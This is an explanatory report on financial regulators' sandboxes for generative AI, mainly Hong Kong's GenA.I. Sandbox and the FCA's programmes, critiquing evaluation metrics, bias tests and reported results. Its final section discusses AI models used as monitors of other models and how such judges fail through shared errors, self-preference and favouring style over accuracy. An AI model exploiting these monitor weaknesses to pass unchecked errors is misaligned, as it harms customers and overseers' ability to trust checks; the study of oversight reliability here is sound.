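# Supervised Sandboxes for Generative AI in Finance and What They Show About Testing Before Deployment

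## What a supervised AI sandbox is and how it differs from other tests

A supervised sandbox is a programme in which a financial regulator selects firms and lets them test a product under its guidance and within agreed limits. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened its sandbox for new financial technology in 2016. Since 2024, regulators in several countries have run similar sandboxes for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Generative AI is usually built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Banks want to use it to answer customers, read loan files and draft reports on suspicious payments, and a sandbox lets them find out how well it does this before wide release.

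The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, set up its GenA.I. Sandbox in 2024 with Cyberport, a local technology hub that supplies the computers. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes how an unnamed participating bank tested whether its customer chatbot would answer people differently depending on who they were. The bank first listed gender, race, age, nationality and income as attributes that could lead to bias. It then wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute and put them to the chatbot one by one. Before scoring the replies, it replaced any demographic words in them with placeholders, so that the word "retired" in one answer would not count as a difference. The bank scored more than 500 results, comparing the wording and meaning of the replies and using a language model to grade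 their clarity and tone.

The bank also outlined two remedies: a standing instruction to the chatbot to stay neutral, and a filter that rewrites loaded words in a customer's question before the model receives it. The HKMA illustrates such a filter with a question about an "elderly retiree", which becomes a question about someone with a low risk tolerance and a fixed income. The rewritten question still assumes that a retiree is cautious and has limited means, though some retirees are wealthy and happy to take risks. A second reader ought to catch a flaw like this, but the HKMA published it as an example of good mitigation.

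A bank could run all of these tests alone. A supervisor mostly helps by raising objections earlier and pushing banks to test for risks. The HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024) offered participants early supervisory feedback, while they could still change the design. It also gave priority to projects that explored a wide range of risk controls, which gave applicants a reason to test for more than speed and cost. For the second round, the HKMA's *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025) stated that every project should include an AI risk management and safety component. The supervisor also sees many banks at once and can share what one learns with the others. Admission to the sandbox is not an endorsement of the product, and a bank that wants to launch it afterwards must still follow the established procedures for adopting new technology.

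### From fintech start-ups to AI

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a feasibility report to the UK Treasury, set out the original design. It defined a sandbox as a "safe space" in which businesses can test new products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The FCA hoped this would help start-ups, which had to pay for authorisation before they could find out whether anyone wanted their product. It also hoped to help firms that already held a licence but worried that the regulator would later take action against them for something it had not objected to at the time.

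Under the FCA's plan, a firm submits a proposal, and the regulator checks that the idea is new, offers a benefit to consumers and needs a sandbox. They then agree on the test's limits, measures of success, reporting and safeguards. The firm runs the test while the FCA monitors it. The firm then writes a final report and, after the FCA's review, decides whether to launch.

The FCA opened applications in June 2016 and admitted firms in cohorts, groups that enter a programme at the same time. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) counted 146 applications for the first two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those firms had tested or were testing when it reported. Each firm had a case officer and an exit plan for ending the test with as little harm to customers as possible. Start-ups with a restricted licence could serve only the number of customers in their test plan.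 The FCA judged the first year a success, largely on its own indicators, and the sandbox still runs. AI is now the most common technology among applicants to the sandbox and a sister advice service. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of these applications involve AI, up from 31% in 2025.

The move to AI changed what firms need from a sandbox. In 2016, a start-up often needed permission to trade, whereas a large bank with a chatbot already has a licence and is more likely to lack computing power, usable test data or a clear idea of what its supervisor will accept.

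### Four designs

Regulators use the word "sandbox" for at least four different arrangements.

The safest kind of sandbox is a computing and data environment with no customers in it. In 2015 the FCA called this a virtual sandbox, where firms would test on public data or data that other firms had contributed, with no risk to consumers. Its current Supercharged Sandbox, which supplies computing power and synthetic data, follows that pattern. Hong Kong's programme mostly does too, although one bank there asked customer volunteers to rate AI-made market commentary videos before launch. The design's weakness is that people who know they are in a test may not behave as they would with their own money at stake.

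Live testing is a supervised trial of a nearly finished system in the real market, with real customers. It produces better evidence but can also do real harm, so the debate is about how to protect customers. The FCA considered copying clinical trials and admitting only customers who had given informed consent. But it worried that less sophisticated customers might not understand which rights they were giving up, and that cautious people would stay out, which would skew the results. It preferred to agree safeguards case by case, and left open testing on customers who did not know about the test, if the protection was strong enough.

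A third design is a temporary exemption from a rule, granted through a waiver. The FCA can also send a letter promising no enforcement action, but only if it is reasonably satisfied that the test breaks no rule, or give a firm individual guidance on what a rule means. Of these three tools, only the waiver permits something that would otherwise be a breach. The FCA warned that a waiver could narrow customers' access to the compensation scheme and affect how the financial ombudsman judges a complaint.

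In the fourth design, the regulator convenes others to do the work, either through an industry consortium that develops shared methods or through a pilot in which independent specialists test firms' products. The FCA's 2015 report described a related idea, a not-for-profit "umbrella" company that would hold a licence, let start-ups run trials under it and monitor them. The FCA expected this to be quicker for start-ups but acknowledged that it might see less of the tests. Singapore later used both the consortium and the independent pilot for generative AI.

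Real programmes mix these designs. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, for instance, describes a programme that combines real customers, an outside technical adviser and the possibility of a waiver.

### The technology, in a bank's terms

Suppose a saver asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to withdraw early from a 12-month fixed deposit. Answering such questions is a use case, meaning one specific application submitted to a sandbox for testing. A language model on its own has no access to the bank's current terms and may state the wrong penalty without any sign of doubt. This error is called a hallucination, a fluent output that is false or has no basis in the source material.

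One defence is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and the model bases its answer on them. For a question about early withdrawal, the software gives the model both the question and the relevant clause. In an example from the HKMA, the reply gives the penalty as 60 days of interest and cites the document and paragraph, so the customer or a member of staff can check it.

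Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples from a particular task. A bank might fine-tune a model on expert-written reports of suspicious transactions so that its drafts follow the expected form. A fine-tuned model answers quickly, but its knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Retrieval keeps up with new terms but takes longer. Several Hong Kong banks therefore combined the two methods. Where customer records are too sensitive to train on, a bank can use synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that resemble real ones without describing real people. For example, a bank could train a fraud detector on invented card payments.

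Either software or people can check the output. With a model as judge, one language model scores or vetoes the output of another, as in the grading of tone in the chatbot trial. The HKMA (2025) made this kind of automated checking a theme of its second cohort. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The FCA's early sandbox used a version of this for automated investment advice. Customers received their report at once, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. A qualified adviser checked the advice before the second message was sent.

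An AI agent is a system built on a generative model that plans steps and takes actions through tools or accounts, so it could close the saver's deposit and move the money as well as answer questions. Trials of agents are recent. In April, the FCA (2026) listed agentic payments among the use cases of its second live-testing cohort, and in August the Hong Kong Government announced a new sandbox cohort of 36 use cases devoted to agents.

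The British material refers repeatedly to the Consumer Duty, the UK rule that requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. For the fixed deposit, this means a bank must consider whether savers understand the penalty, as well as whether the chatbot quoted it correctly.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a credit score

A conventional credit-scoring model produces a single number, which is the same every time for the same application, and the bank can later compare its scores with who repaid. Generative AI produces open-ended output such as text, which can vary for the same input, and there is often no later outcome to check it against.

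Generative AI's outputs are open-ended. There are dozens of good ways to explain a withdrawal penalty, so a tester can't check for a single right answer and needs some stand-in for quality. One common stand-in is how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. But "the penalty is 60 days of interest" and "the penalty is 90 days of interest" share nearly all their words, and one of them is wrong. Measures based on meaning handle paraphrase better but can still miss a changed figure. Using a second model as a judge may catch the error, but that model's own errors also need measuring.

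The outputs also vary between runs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them with some randomness. Engineers control this randomness through a setting called temperature. The HKMA describes a bank that kept the temperature between 0.1 and 0.3 to limit made-up content. At zero the output becomes nearly repeatable, but a small change in the wording of a question can still change the answer considerably. In the bias trial described above, two replies to a pair of questions may differ because of the customer's age or by chance. To tell which, a tester needs to know how much replies differ when the question is exactly the same. The HKMA's account doesn't include such a comparison.

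A small test can easily miss rare errors. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer once in 200 times, a test of 100 independent questions has about a 61% chance of finding no errors (0.995 to the power of 100). A bank that then used the chatbot to answer 10,000 questions a day would give about 50 wrong answers daily.

The model may change after the test. Many banks rent a model from a supplier, and the HKMA notes that such closed models make it harder for users to see updates. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports similar concerns from firms and other organisations, some of which describe large models inside suppliers' products that change continuously without the user seeing it. A good result in March may therefore not apply to the version customers use in June. The respondents also had no agreed pass mark. They asked whether accuracy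 should be 90% or 95%, and whether a system should match the human process it replaces or clearly beat it.

In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), writing as head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which also includes the setting, governance, human reviewers, and controls on inputs and outputs. On this view, the same model could be acceptable behind one bank's controls and unacceptable behind another's, so testing has to cover more than the model, and a supplier's test results cannot establish whether the model is acceptable at either bank.

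### Five questions for every programme

Programmes with similar names differ so much that it helps to compare them on five points: whose data the firm used, whether real customers were exposed, whether the regulator relaxed any rule, who scored the result, and what was published.

In the Hong Kong bias trial, the bank wrote the test questions itself, so the trial did not cover the odd, angry or half-finished messages that customers send. No customer was exposed, so the trial was harmless, but nobody could observe what a customer would do with a biased reply. The HKMA's sandbox rules offer no waivers. The bank scored the results itself, whereas in the FCA's live testing the regulator and the firm assess the findings jointly. The HKMA published the method and the number of results but not the scores, so another bank could copy the test, but an outsider cannot tell whether the chatbot was biased.

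The last question also determines what kind of evidence a reader has. HSBC (2025) announced that it had completed chatbot experiments in the same sandbox, using simulated customer interactions. One of its executives said the tests had confirmed that the chatbot could feasibly handle customers without passing them to human staff. The bank gave no error rate, so this is a participant's claim about itself, which is weaker evidence than a published measurement. Regulators' publications can also mix sandbox results with other evidence. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, draws on sandbox trials, conversations with industry and ordinary supervision. If supervisors found a fault in a product already on sale, that is not evidence that a sandbox would have caught it.

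## Hong Kong's first trials: fifteen uses of generative AI in banks

The HKMA received more than 40 proposals for the first cohort of its GenA.I. Sandbox and accepted 15 use cases from 10 banks, which worked with four technology partners. The banks included HSBC, Standard Chartered, Bank of China (Hong Kong) and the digital bank Livi, and the partners included Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. Testing started in January 2025, according to the HKMA (2025), and ended on 31 October 2025 with an industry symposium. In *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*, Chu (2025), the HKMA's head of banking supervision, compared the sandbox to an academy whose first class had graduated.

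In choosing among the proposals, the HKMA considered how new and how technically complex each idea was, how much it could contribute to the rest of the industry, and whether the bank would make fair use of the shared computers. Fair use mattered because the banks all ran their trials at Cyberport's Artificial Intelligence Supercomputing Centre. The criteria did not include possible harm to customers, although the HKMA had separately promised priority to projects that explored a wide range of risk controls. Preferring complex projects also has a drawback, because a simple tool that thousands of customers would use might teach a supervisor more about consumer protection than a sophisticated one for a few analysts.

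Most of the tools were for staff. Only two of the seven example uses the HKMA lists are for customers: a banking chatbot and a tool that gives advice on financial knowledge and news. The others help employees approve loans, check customers' identities, investigate fraud, block fraudulent account openings and report suspicious transactions.

### The consumer protection rules

Six days after it launched the sandbox in August 2024, the HKMA sent all banks a circular on generative AI in customer-facing applications, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The circular, which remains in force, extends principles from 2019 on big data and AI. It makes a bank's board and senior management accountable for every AI-driven decision. In the early stage of deployment, banks should keep a human in the loop to make sure that outputs are accurate and not misleading.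 They should also let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should let customers request a review of the AI's decision.

Other principles cover fairness, disclosure and privacy. Outputs should not unfairly disadvantage any group of customers, and banks should tell customers that they are using generative AI, what they are using it for and what its limitations are. The HKMA also encourages banks to use the technology to protect customers, for example by identifying vulnerable customers who need more explanation or warning customers about risky payments.

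These principles leave banks a lot of room. The HKMA does not define when the early stage ends, and it asks for an opt-out only "as far as practicable". The circular covers only customer-facing applications, which leaves out most of the sandbox's uses. Banks may not tip off a suspect, so a report on a suspicious payment never reaches the customer it names, but a mistake in it could bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

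It is also hard to keep a human in the loop with a chatbot, because nobody can approve each reply in a live conversation without making the customer wait. In practice, the customer's main protection is the option to switch to a person. HSBC presented its sandbox chatbot as able to manage without such handovers. That is compatible with the circular if staff remain available to customers who want them, as many probably will. In an HSBC survey of more than 500 of its customers, 80% were willing to use generative AI to manage their finances, but 49% doubted the accuracy of AI services.

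### Drafting reports of suspicious transactions

When a bank suspects that a payment involves the proceeds of crime, it must file a suspicious transaction report. Banks and other organisations filed 147,660 of these in 2024, according to the Hong Kong Police Force (2025). A large part of the work is writing the narrative, which explains who moved the money, where it went and why the pattern looks suspicious. One bank in the sandbox tested using a language model to draft this narrative, and the HKMA describes this trial in more detail than most of the others.

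The bank used Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The bank worked in three cycles, and in the first it used the model as supplied. The drafts had some of the structure of staff reports, but the language was imprecise and the content lacked depth. The bank considered them too poor to be worth scoring.

In the second cycle, the bank wrote better instructions and included a few examples for the model to imitate. The tone became more consistent and the model used the right terminology more often. But the bank's two automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, were both below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

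For the third cycle, the bank fine-tuned the model on 1,000 narratives annotated for money flows, behaviour patterns and risk. Both scores rose above 0.86. The HKMA calls this excellent performance and concludes that the model is a viable tool for supporting investigators.

The trial is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to write in the style of an expert report, which better instructions alone had not done. It is much weaker evidence that the drafts were accurate, because of what the two scores measure.

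### What BLEU and ROUGE measure

Researchers developed BLEU to evaluate machine translation and ROUGE to evaluate summaries. Both compare a machine's draft with a reference text, usually written by a person, by counting the words and phrases they share. BLEU measures how much of the draft also occurs in the reference, so padding lowers the score. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference also occurs in the draft, so it falls when the draft leaves things out.

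The usual formula for BLEU is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the draft's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word phrases that do, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference. It equals 1 if the draft is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the draft. ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the draft.

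Suppose an investigator wrote this 20-word sentence: "The account received 46 transfers from unrelated people in three days, and the customer moved the whole balance to Macau." The table compares two possible drafts with it.

| Draft | Accurate? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, with "Manila" in place of "Macau" | No | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Over three days, 46 payments from strangers reached the account, and its holder then sent everything to Macau." | Yes | 0 | 0.45 |

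The first draft would send investigators to the wrong place, but it scores 0.95 because 19 of its 20 words match the reference. The second is accurate, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word phrase with the reference. In both scores, a wrong destination counts no more than a wrong preposition. A bank usually calculates BLEU over many sentences at once, so a score of exactly zero is rare in practice, but an accurate draft can still score low because its wording differs from the reference.

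The bank's initial ROUGE score, below 0.02, is also strangely low. Two English reports about bank transfers would normally share more than 2% of their words, if only "the", "account" and "transfer". The bank probably counted longer phrases, or the drafts differed from the references in something basic such as language or layout. The HKMA says the formatting was still inadequate at that point, so part of the jump to 0.86 may come from fixing it.

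A BLEU score above 0.86 is also remarkably high. Two professionals who translate the same text independently usually score far lower against each other. Most likely, the bank's reports follow a template and the model learned its standard phrases, or the test cases may have closely resembled the training cases. Banks in the sandbox typically held back about 10% of their data for a final test, but the HKMA does not say how many reports this bank scored or how it chose them.

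A better test would check the things that make a report useful to the police. By the standards in the HKMA's *Feedback on Suspicious Transaction Reports and Money Laundering Trend* (2026), a good report shows all the subject's accounts, the type of crime the bank suspects and the indicators that made it suspicious. A tester could check each of these against the case file. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes a similar test in Singapore, where testers extracted data from an anti-money-laundering assistant's responses and compared them with known correct answers.

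### Testing the facts separately

One bank in the Hong Kong cohort made this kind of check easier by splitting the writing of a fraud investigation report into two tasks, extracting data from the sources and generating the report from those data. The bank used generative AI for the extraction and concentrated its fine-tuning there. A tester can count wrong names, dates and amounts in the extracted data, before they reach the report and become harder to spot.

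Hang Seng Bank tested data extraction on synthetic cases in its fraud investigation trial. The extracted data matched the reference data at a rate of more than 90%, according to the bank's announcement, as reported in 信報財經新聞's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. The bank was reporting on its own trial, but this match rate is closer to a measure of accuracy than a BLEU score is.

Even so, 90% may not be enough. If the figure applies to each item of data, and errors occur independently, a report with ten items has a 35% chance of being entirely correct (0.9 to the power of 10). Errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so the true share of perfect reports could be higher. But accuracy could be lower on real case files, which may be messier than synthetic ones. Synthetic data protected customers' privacy during the trial, but the bank learned less about how the system would handle a badly scanned letter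 or a victim's confused account of events.

In another trial, a bank using a model to extract data from fraud alerts and transaction records traced some of the model's hallucinations to overfitting, which means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones. For example, if most cases in a small training set involve transfers to one bank, the model may name that bank in a new case that doesn't involve it. The bank running the trial had too little training data, so it created variations on the transactions to give the model a wider range of examples. The HKMA does not report how often the model hallucinated before or after this change.

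Overfitting is a particular concern for the model that drafted suspicious transaction reports. Learning the standard phrases in 1,000 narratives would raise its BLEU score, but could also lead it to use those phrases where the facts don't support them. The bank would need to count invented details as well as matching words to check for this.

A third bank found that product and service names in its training data caused unexpected errors. It trained the model to write placeholders instead, so that the bank could fill in the correct names or values from a live database. This is more dependable than telling the model to be careful, because the model no longer has to recall details such as fees, although it can still put a placeholder in the wrong sentence.

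### How small a model can be

Several banks tested whether they could use small models, which are cheaper to run and answer faster. One bank compared two models from the same family and found that the 14-billion-parameter version took about half as long as the 32-billion version and achieved around 80% of its performance. A bank might accept lower performance in exchange for speed when sorting incoming documents, but not when deciding whether to report a customer to the police.

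The most detailed study of small models concerned investment research. A bank fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to read financial news and identify investment opportunities. It trained the model on analyses by a much larger model, which had worked through news articles step by step and linked each one to industries that might gain or lose. To measure progress, the bank had a language model compare each version of the small model with the next on 500 test articles, judging whether the reasoning was logical and how well the analysis covered the affected industries.

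The first version covered 50% more industries than the original model. For the second, the bank replaced half of the training data with augmented data, and the judge preferred the new analyses in 60% of cases, mainly for their coverage. For the third, the bank retrained the whole model. The judge preferred the third version's logic in more than 70% of cases and its coverage in 69%. The HKMA concludes that the final version came close to the large model's performance.

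The first version had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that takes less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. If one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, almost 17 million in all, LoRA can express the changes to it as the product of two narrow grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Another bank reported losing less than 3% in accuracy by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Chu described a team that used the method to adapt a model for product recommendations in days instead of months. Easier retraining lets banks update their models often, but each updated model is initially untested.

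The news study has a similar weakness to the trial with BLEU and ROUGE. The bank's "hit rate" measured how often the small model agreed with a large model's analysis. If the large model wrongly linked a drought to a rise in steel prices, the small model would score a hit by repeating the mistake. The judge was also a language model, and its reliability needs testing too. The HKMA does not mention any comparison with later market movements, which would have been possible because news articles are dated and share prices are public.

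### Chatbots, languages and bias

Hong Kong's banks serve customers in English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. One bank built a chatbot for all three, starting with English questions and answers that its staff had taken by hand from the bank's public websites. When the bank fine-tuned a small trial model, the model performed better in some languages than in others. The bank then translated the English set into both written forms of Chinese so that all three had equal weight in the training data.

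The trial exposed this problem before it could affect any customers. Customers can't easily notice that answers are worse in one language, since few people ask their bank the same question in two languages. The HKMA does not state which language did worst, how large the gap was or whether the new data closed it. Translation can also introduce errors because banking terms differ between Traditional and Simplified Chinese, and the HKMA advises extra checks for this.

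After translating the data, the bank tested the chatbot on questions it had not seen and added material on subjects where it did badly. It also broke complicated questions into simple ones and used language models to suggest rephrasings, which human experts reviewed. These steps probably improved the chatbot, but the questions came from the bank's websites, whereas customers often ask about two problems at once or leave out an important detail.

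The bias test described in the previous section used some of the same measures as the trial on suspicious transactions. The bank compared the wording of the masked replies to each pair of questions using BLEU and ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It compared their meaning using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. If the bank divided its roughly 500 results evenly among the five attributes, it had about 100 for each.

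Similarity is a more sensible measure here than in the trial on suspicious transactions, because a fair chatbot should often give two customers the same answer. But it can still mislead. If the chatbot quoted a man an interest rate of 5% and a woman 6%, the replies would score as almost identical on every one of these measures. A good adviser might also give quite different answers to a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who both asked about a 30-year mortgage. A person would have to read the pairs that differ and decide whether the difference is justified.

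### The "elderly retiree"

The HKMA's suggested filter, which turns an "elderly retiree" into someone with a low risk tolerance and a fixed income, replaces one stereotype with another. It also removes information that could protect the customer. An elderly person may need the money soon for medical care, have no salary to make up a loss, or be under pressure from a relative or a fraudster. These risks don't apply to every old person, but age is a reason to ask about them. The rewritten question would equally fit a 30-year-old with a steady salary and a dislike of risk, so it gives the model no basis for treating the two customers differently.

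This conflicts with the 2024 circular in which the HKMA encourages banks to use AI to identify vulnerable customers. A chatbot can't do that if the filter has already deleted the details that show a customer is vulnerable. In the same circular, the HKMA suggests anonymising certain categories of data as one way to avoid bias, but it does not explain how a bank should choose between the two.

A bank could avoid the conflict by using both the original question and the filtered one. A separate check could read the customer's own words and decide whether to offer more explanation or a member of staff. The model that discusses products could receive the filtered, neutral question and ask the customer directly about risk, income and when they will need the money. The bank would have to test this arrangement for missed signs of vulnerability as well as for unequal treatment. The HKMA's account of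 the bias test mentions only unequal treatment.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

Another trial dealt with a common problem in customer checks. When a bank searches news and other sources for a customer's name and finds a match, it has to decide whether the match refers to the same person. The bank in this trial trained a model to sort matches into "Relevant", "Irrelevant" and "Not Sure". The "Not Sure" label had low precision, meaning that many of the matches the model put there belonged in another category. The HKMA attributes this to a shortage of ambiguous examples in the training data.

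The bank responded by setting a threshold based on the model's estimated probabilities. Cases with too much uncertainty went to compliance experts, and the bank used their decisions to improve the model. This is a reasonable way to keep humans in the loop, because it saves their time for the cases where they are most needed.

Its success depends on how accurately the model flags ambiguous matches, which the HKMA does not report. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 matches are truly ambiguous. The model flags 150 as doubtful, and 60 of those are truly ambiguous. Its precision is 40%, and the experts waste time on 90 clear cases. The more serious problem is the other 40 ambiguous cases, which the model has labelled "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" and which no expert will see. Some of them may involve an innocent customer who shares a name with a criminal. The experts' feedback won't correct these mistakes,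 because the bank collects it only on flagged cases. To find them, the bank would also have to review a random sample of the matches that the model did not flag.

One bank fine-tuned a model to assess whether small and medium-sized businesses qualified for a loan, and required it to set out its reasoning in steps. In the HKMA's illustration, the model compares the applicant's revenue and debt coverage ratio with the bank's minimum requirements before it recommends approval. A loan officer can quickly check whether these figures and rules are right, but it is harder to notice something the model left out, such as the loss of the applicant's main customer. A tidy explanation may also make the officer less likely to look for omissions.

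### Reported savings and missing results

The HKMA reports several business outcomes from the cohort. Banks cut the time to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30–80%. The time to process a memo fell from one day to about five minutes. Users rated 86% of AI outputs favourably and more than 70% of the credit assessments as valuable references. One bank, which had previously analysed only a sample of case narratives, used its model to analyse all of them.

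With savings of this size, a report that used to take an hour would take between 12 and 42 minutes. But the HKMA does not say whether these times include checking the draft. Comparing each name and amount with the case file could use up much of the time saved, and skipping that step would send more errors to the police. The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) accepts that the volume of reporting is a poor measure of success and calls for evidence that AI improves detection.

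The ratings are also hard to interpret because the HKMA does not state how many people gave them, what scale they used, or whether they had checked the outputs first. A fluent report with a wrong account number could easily get a good rating from someone who had not opened the file. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, made the figure sound stronger by reporting that 86% of users had rated the system positively, when the HKMA's figure refers to outputs.

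The HKMA's report on the cohort contains no error rates from live use and no information on harm to customers. It describes banks testing their systems with deliberately misleading inputs, but not how often those inputs succeeded. It also does not state whether any of the 15 use cases failed or whether a bank dropped one. Its appendix lists "examples of proposed use cases", a heading also used in the Hong Kong Government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024), before testing had begun. HSBC (2024) announced four planned uses, including analysing phone calls in real time to help monitor transactions, but the HKMA's report does not show which of the four worked. The appendix does link to fact sheets from nine of the ten banks, with a note that these do not necessarily represent the HKMA's views.

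Successful trials are easier to publicise, and banks may be reluctant to join a sandbox if the supervisor will announce their failures. But the HKMA could have published failures without naming the banks, as it did with the language imbalance and the "Not Sure" category. Those two problems are among the most useful findings in its report, because other banks are likely to run into them. An abandoned project could be just as informative, especially if the bank stopped because it could not make the system safe.

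One sandbox project has since produced results from real use. The HKMA describes a digital bank that began a trial in June 2025 and put a first version into operation within three months. The dates fit the first cohort, although the HKMA does not specify the bank's cohort. The system examines the photographs that people submit when they open an account remotely. It looks for faces that appear in several customers' photographs and for suspicious or repeated backgrounds, which may show that one criminal controls many accounts. In one case, the system linked more than 200 accounts through details such as similar vehicles or furniture.

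The first results were only 65–70% accurate. The bank studied the errors and began to label the suspicious part of each image, which greatly improved the model's learning. It also cut the time needed to compare a picture with a million others from 5–7 days to 1–3 seconds. The HKMA reports that the bank now detects 30% more accounts used to move criminal money, and that its transaction monitoring produces 25% fewer alerts because the bank stops more criminals at the start. The HKMA gives no final accuracy figure and does not report how many honest applicants the system flagged. Some may have been flagged because their furnished flats look like their neighbours'.

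## Hong Kong's second trials: using AI to check AI and to detect deepfakes

The second cohort of Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox was almost twice the size of the first. The HKMA chose 27 use cases from more than 60 proposals. They came from 20 banks, which worked with 14 technology partners. The HKMA announced the selection on 15 October 2025, and the banks began their trials in early 2026. On 15 October 2026, the HKMA said that the technical tests had ended with positive results and that more than 60% of the use cases had explored AI agents, as 卢 (2026) reported in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*.

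The HKMA does not appear to have published a report on these trials like the one on the first cohort, so the public evidence consists of its brief summary and announcements by banks and their suppliers. An outsider can't tell what the HKMA counts as a positive result, or whether any of the 27 projects failed.

The HKMA's *Second cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2025) gives examples of what the banks planned, including several AI agents that manage a loan portfolio together, a voicebot for customer service, and stronger defences against people who fool facial recognition. Small banks such as Tai Sang and Chiyu joined HSBC and Standard Chartered. The HKMA ran workshops to help banks find suppliers and turn a problem into a project. One workshop dealt with deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people, and included digital banks and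 small and medium-sized banks. Buying a tool is easier for a small bank than supervising it afterwards. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported that smaller banks could have trouble with model governance, the work of approving and monitoring models.

The HKMA also widened its "fair use" selection criterion. In the first cohort, this meant fair use of the shared computers. In the second, it also covered whether a bank would use its tool responsibly and without harming others. The terms required every bank to include a risk management component but only recommended validating the system's safety during the trial. A bank could therefore add a filter against bias without measuring whether it worked.

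### How one model checks another

The HKMA uses the phrase "A.I. vs. A.I." for both quality control and fraud defence. In quality control, one model checks what another has written. In fraud defence, a bank uses AI to detect criminals' fakes, or attacks its own systems with fakes to find weaknesses.

When it launched the cohort, the HKMA encouraged banks to use AI in their second and third lines of defence. The first line is the staff who run a product, the second is risk and compliance, and the third is internal audit. Second- and third-line staff can read only a sample of what a chatbot writes, whereas another AI model can read all of it.

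Take the saver who asks about the penalty for closing a fixed deposit early. A typical checking system would handle the question in four steps:

1. The software finds the relevant clause and a first model drafts a reply.
2. A second model receives the question, the clause and the draft. It checks whether the penalty matches the clause, whether the tone is suitable, and whether the reply breaks a rule, for example by recommending an investment without asking about the customer's circumstances.
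3. The second model passes the draft, rejects it or marks it as doubtful.
4. The software sends an approved draft to the customer, returns a rejected one to the first model for rewriting, and passes a doubtful one to a member of staff.

Hang Seng Bank plans to test a reviewer of this kind in Sandbox++, the successor programme. According to 信報財經新聞, the reviewer will check a chatbot's replies for accuracy, tone and compliance before customers see them.

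This arrangement partly solves the problem of keeping a human in the loop during a live conversation, because most customers get an immediate answer and staff see only the difficult cases. But, as with the name matches in the first cohort, a mistake that the second model approves with high confidence never reaches staff.

### How reliable a model is as a judge

AI models are less reliable at judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) showed this using several sets of questions, including a new one on business and finance. Human annotators marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared these marks with model judges' verdicts. Agreement was good overall but fell on questions the judge had got wrong. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. With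 good reference answers, a small judge agreed with the annotators more often than a much stronger judge that relied on answers written by a model.

This is more encouraging for questions about fees, where the bank can give the judge the official clause, than for questions such as whether a customer should repay a mortgage early, where no such clause exists.

A second weakness is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also had similar errors across companies.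 A bank that buys its judge from a different supplier therefore gets a less independent check than it might expect.

Shared errors can undo much of the benefit of checking. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 200 of them wrong, and the judge catches 90% of errors. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, 20 wrong replies reach customers. Now suppose that in half of the 200 cases the judge makes the same error as the chatbot and approves the reply. It still catches 90% of the other 100, but 110 wrong replies reach customers.

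A bank could easily overlook the need to test a judge on the chatbot's real mistakes as well as planted ones. It can plant errors by changing a figure in some correct replies, then count how many changes the judge notices. But the chatbot makes different errors by itself, so the judge may do well on the planted ones and still miss the real ones. People have to collect the real mistakes by checking replies against the documents.

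AI judges also have biases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum, Datta and colleagues, 2025) found that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. In a bank, such a judge might approve a polite, well-organised reply that states the wrong penalty and reject a blunt but correct one.

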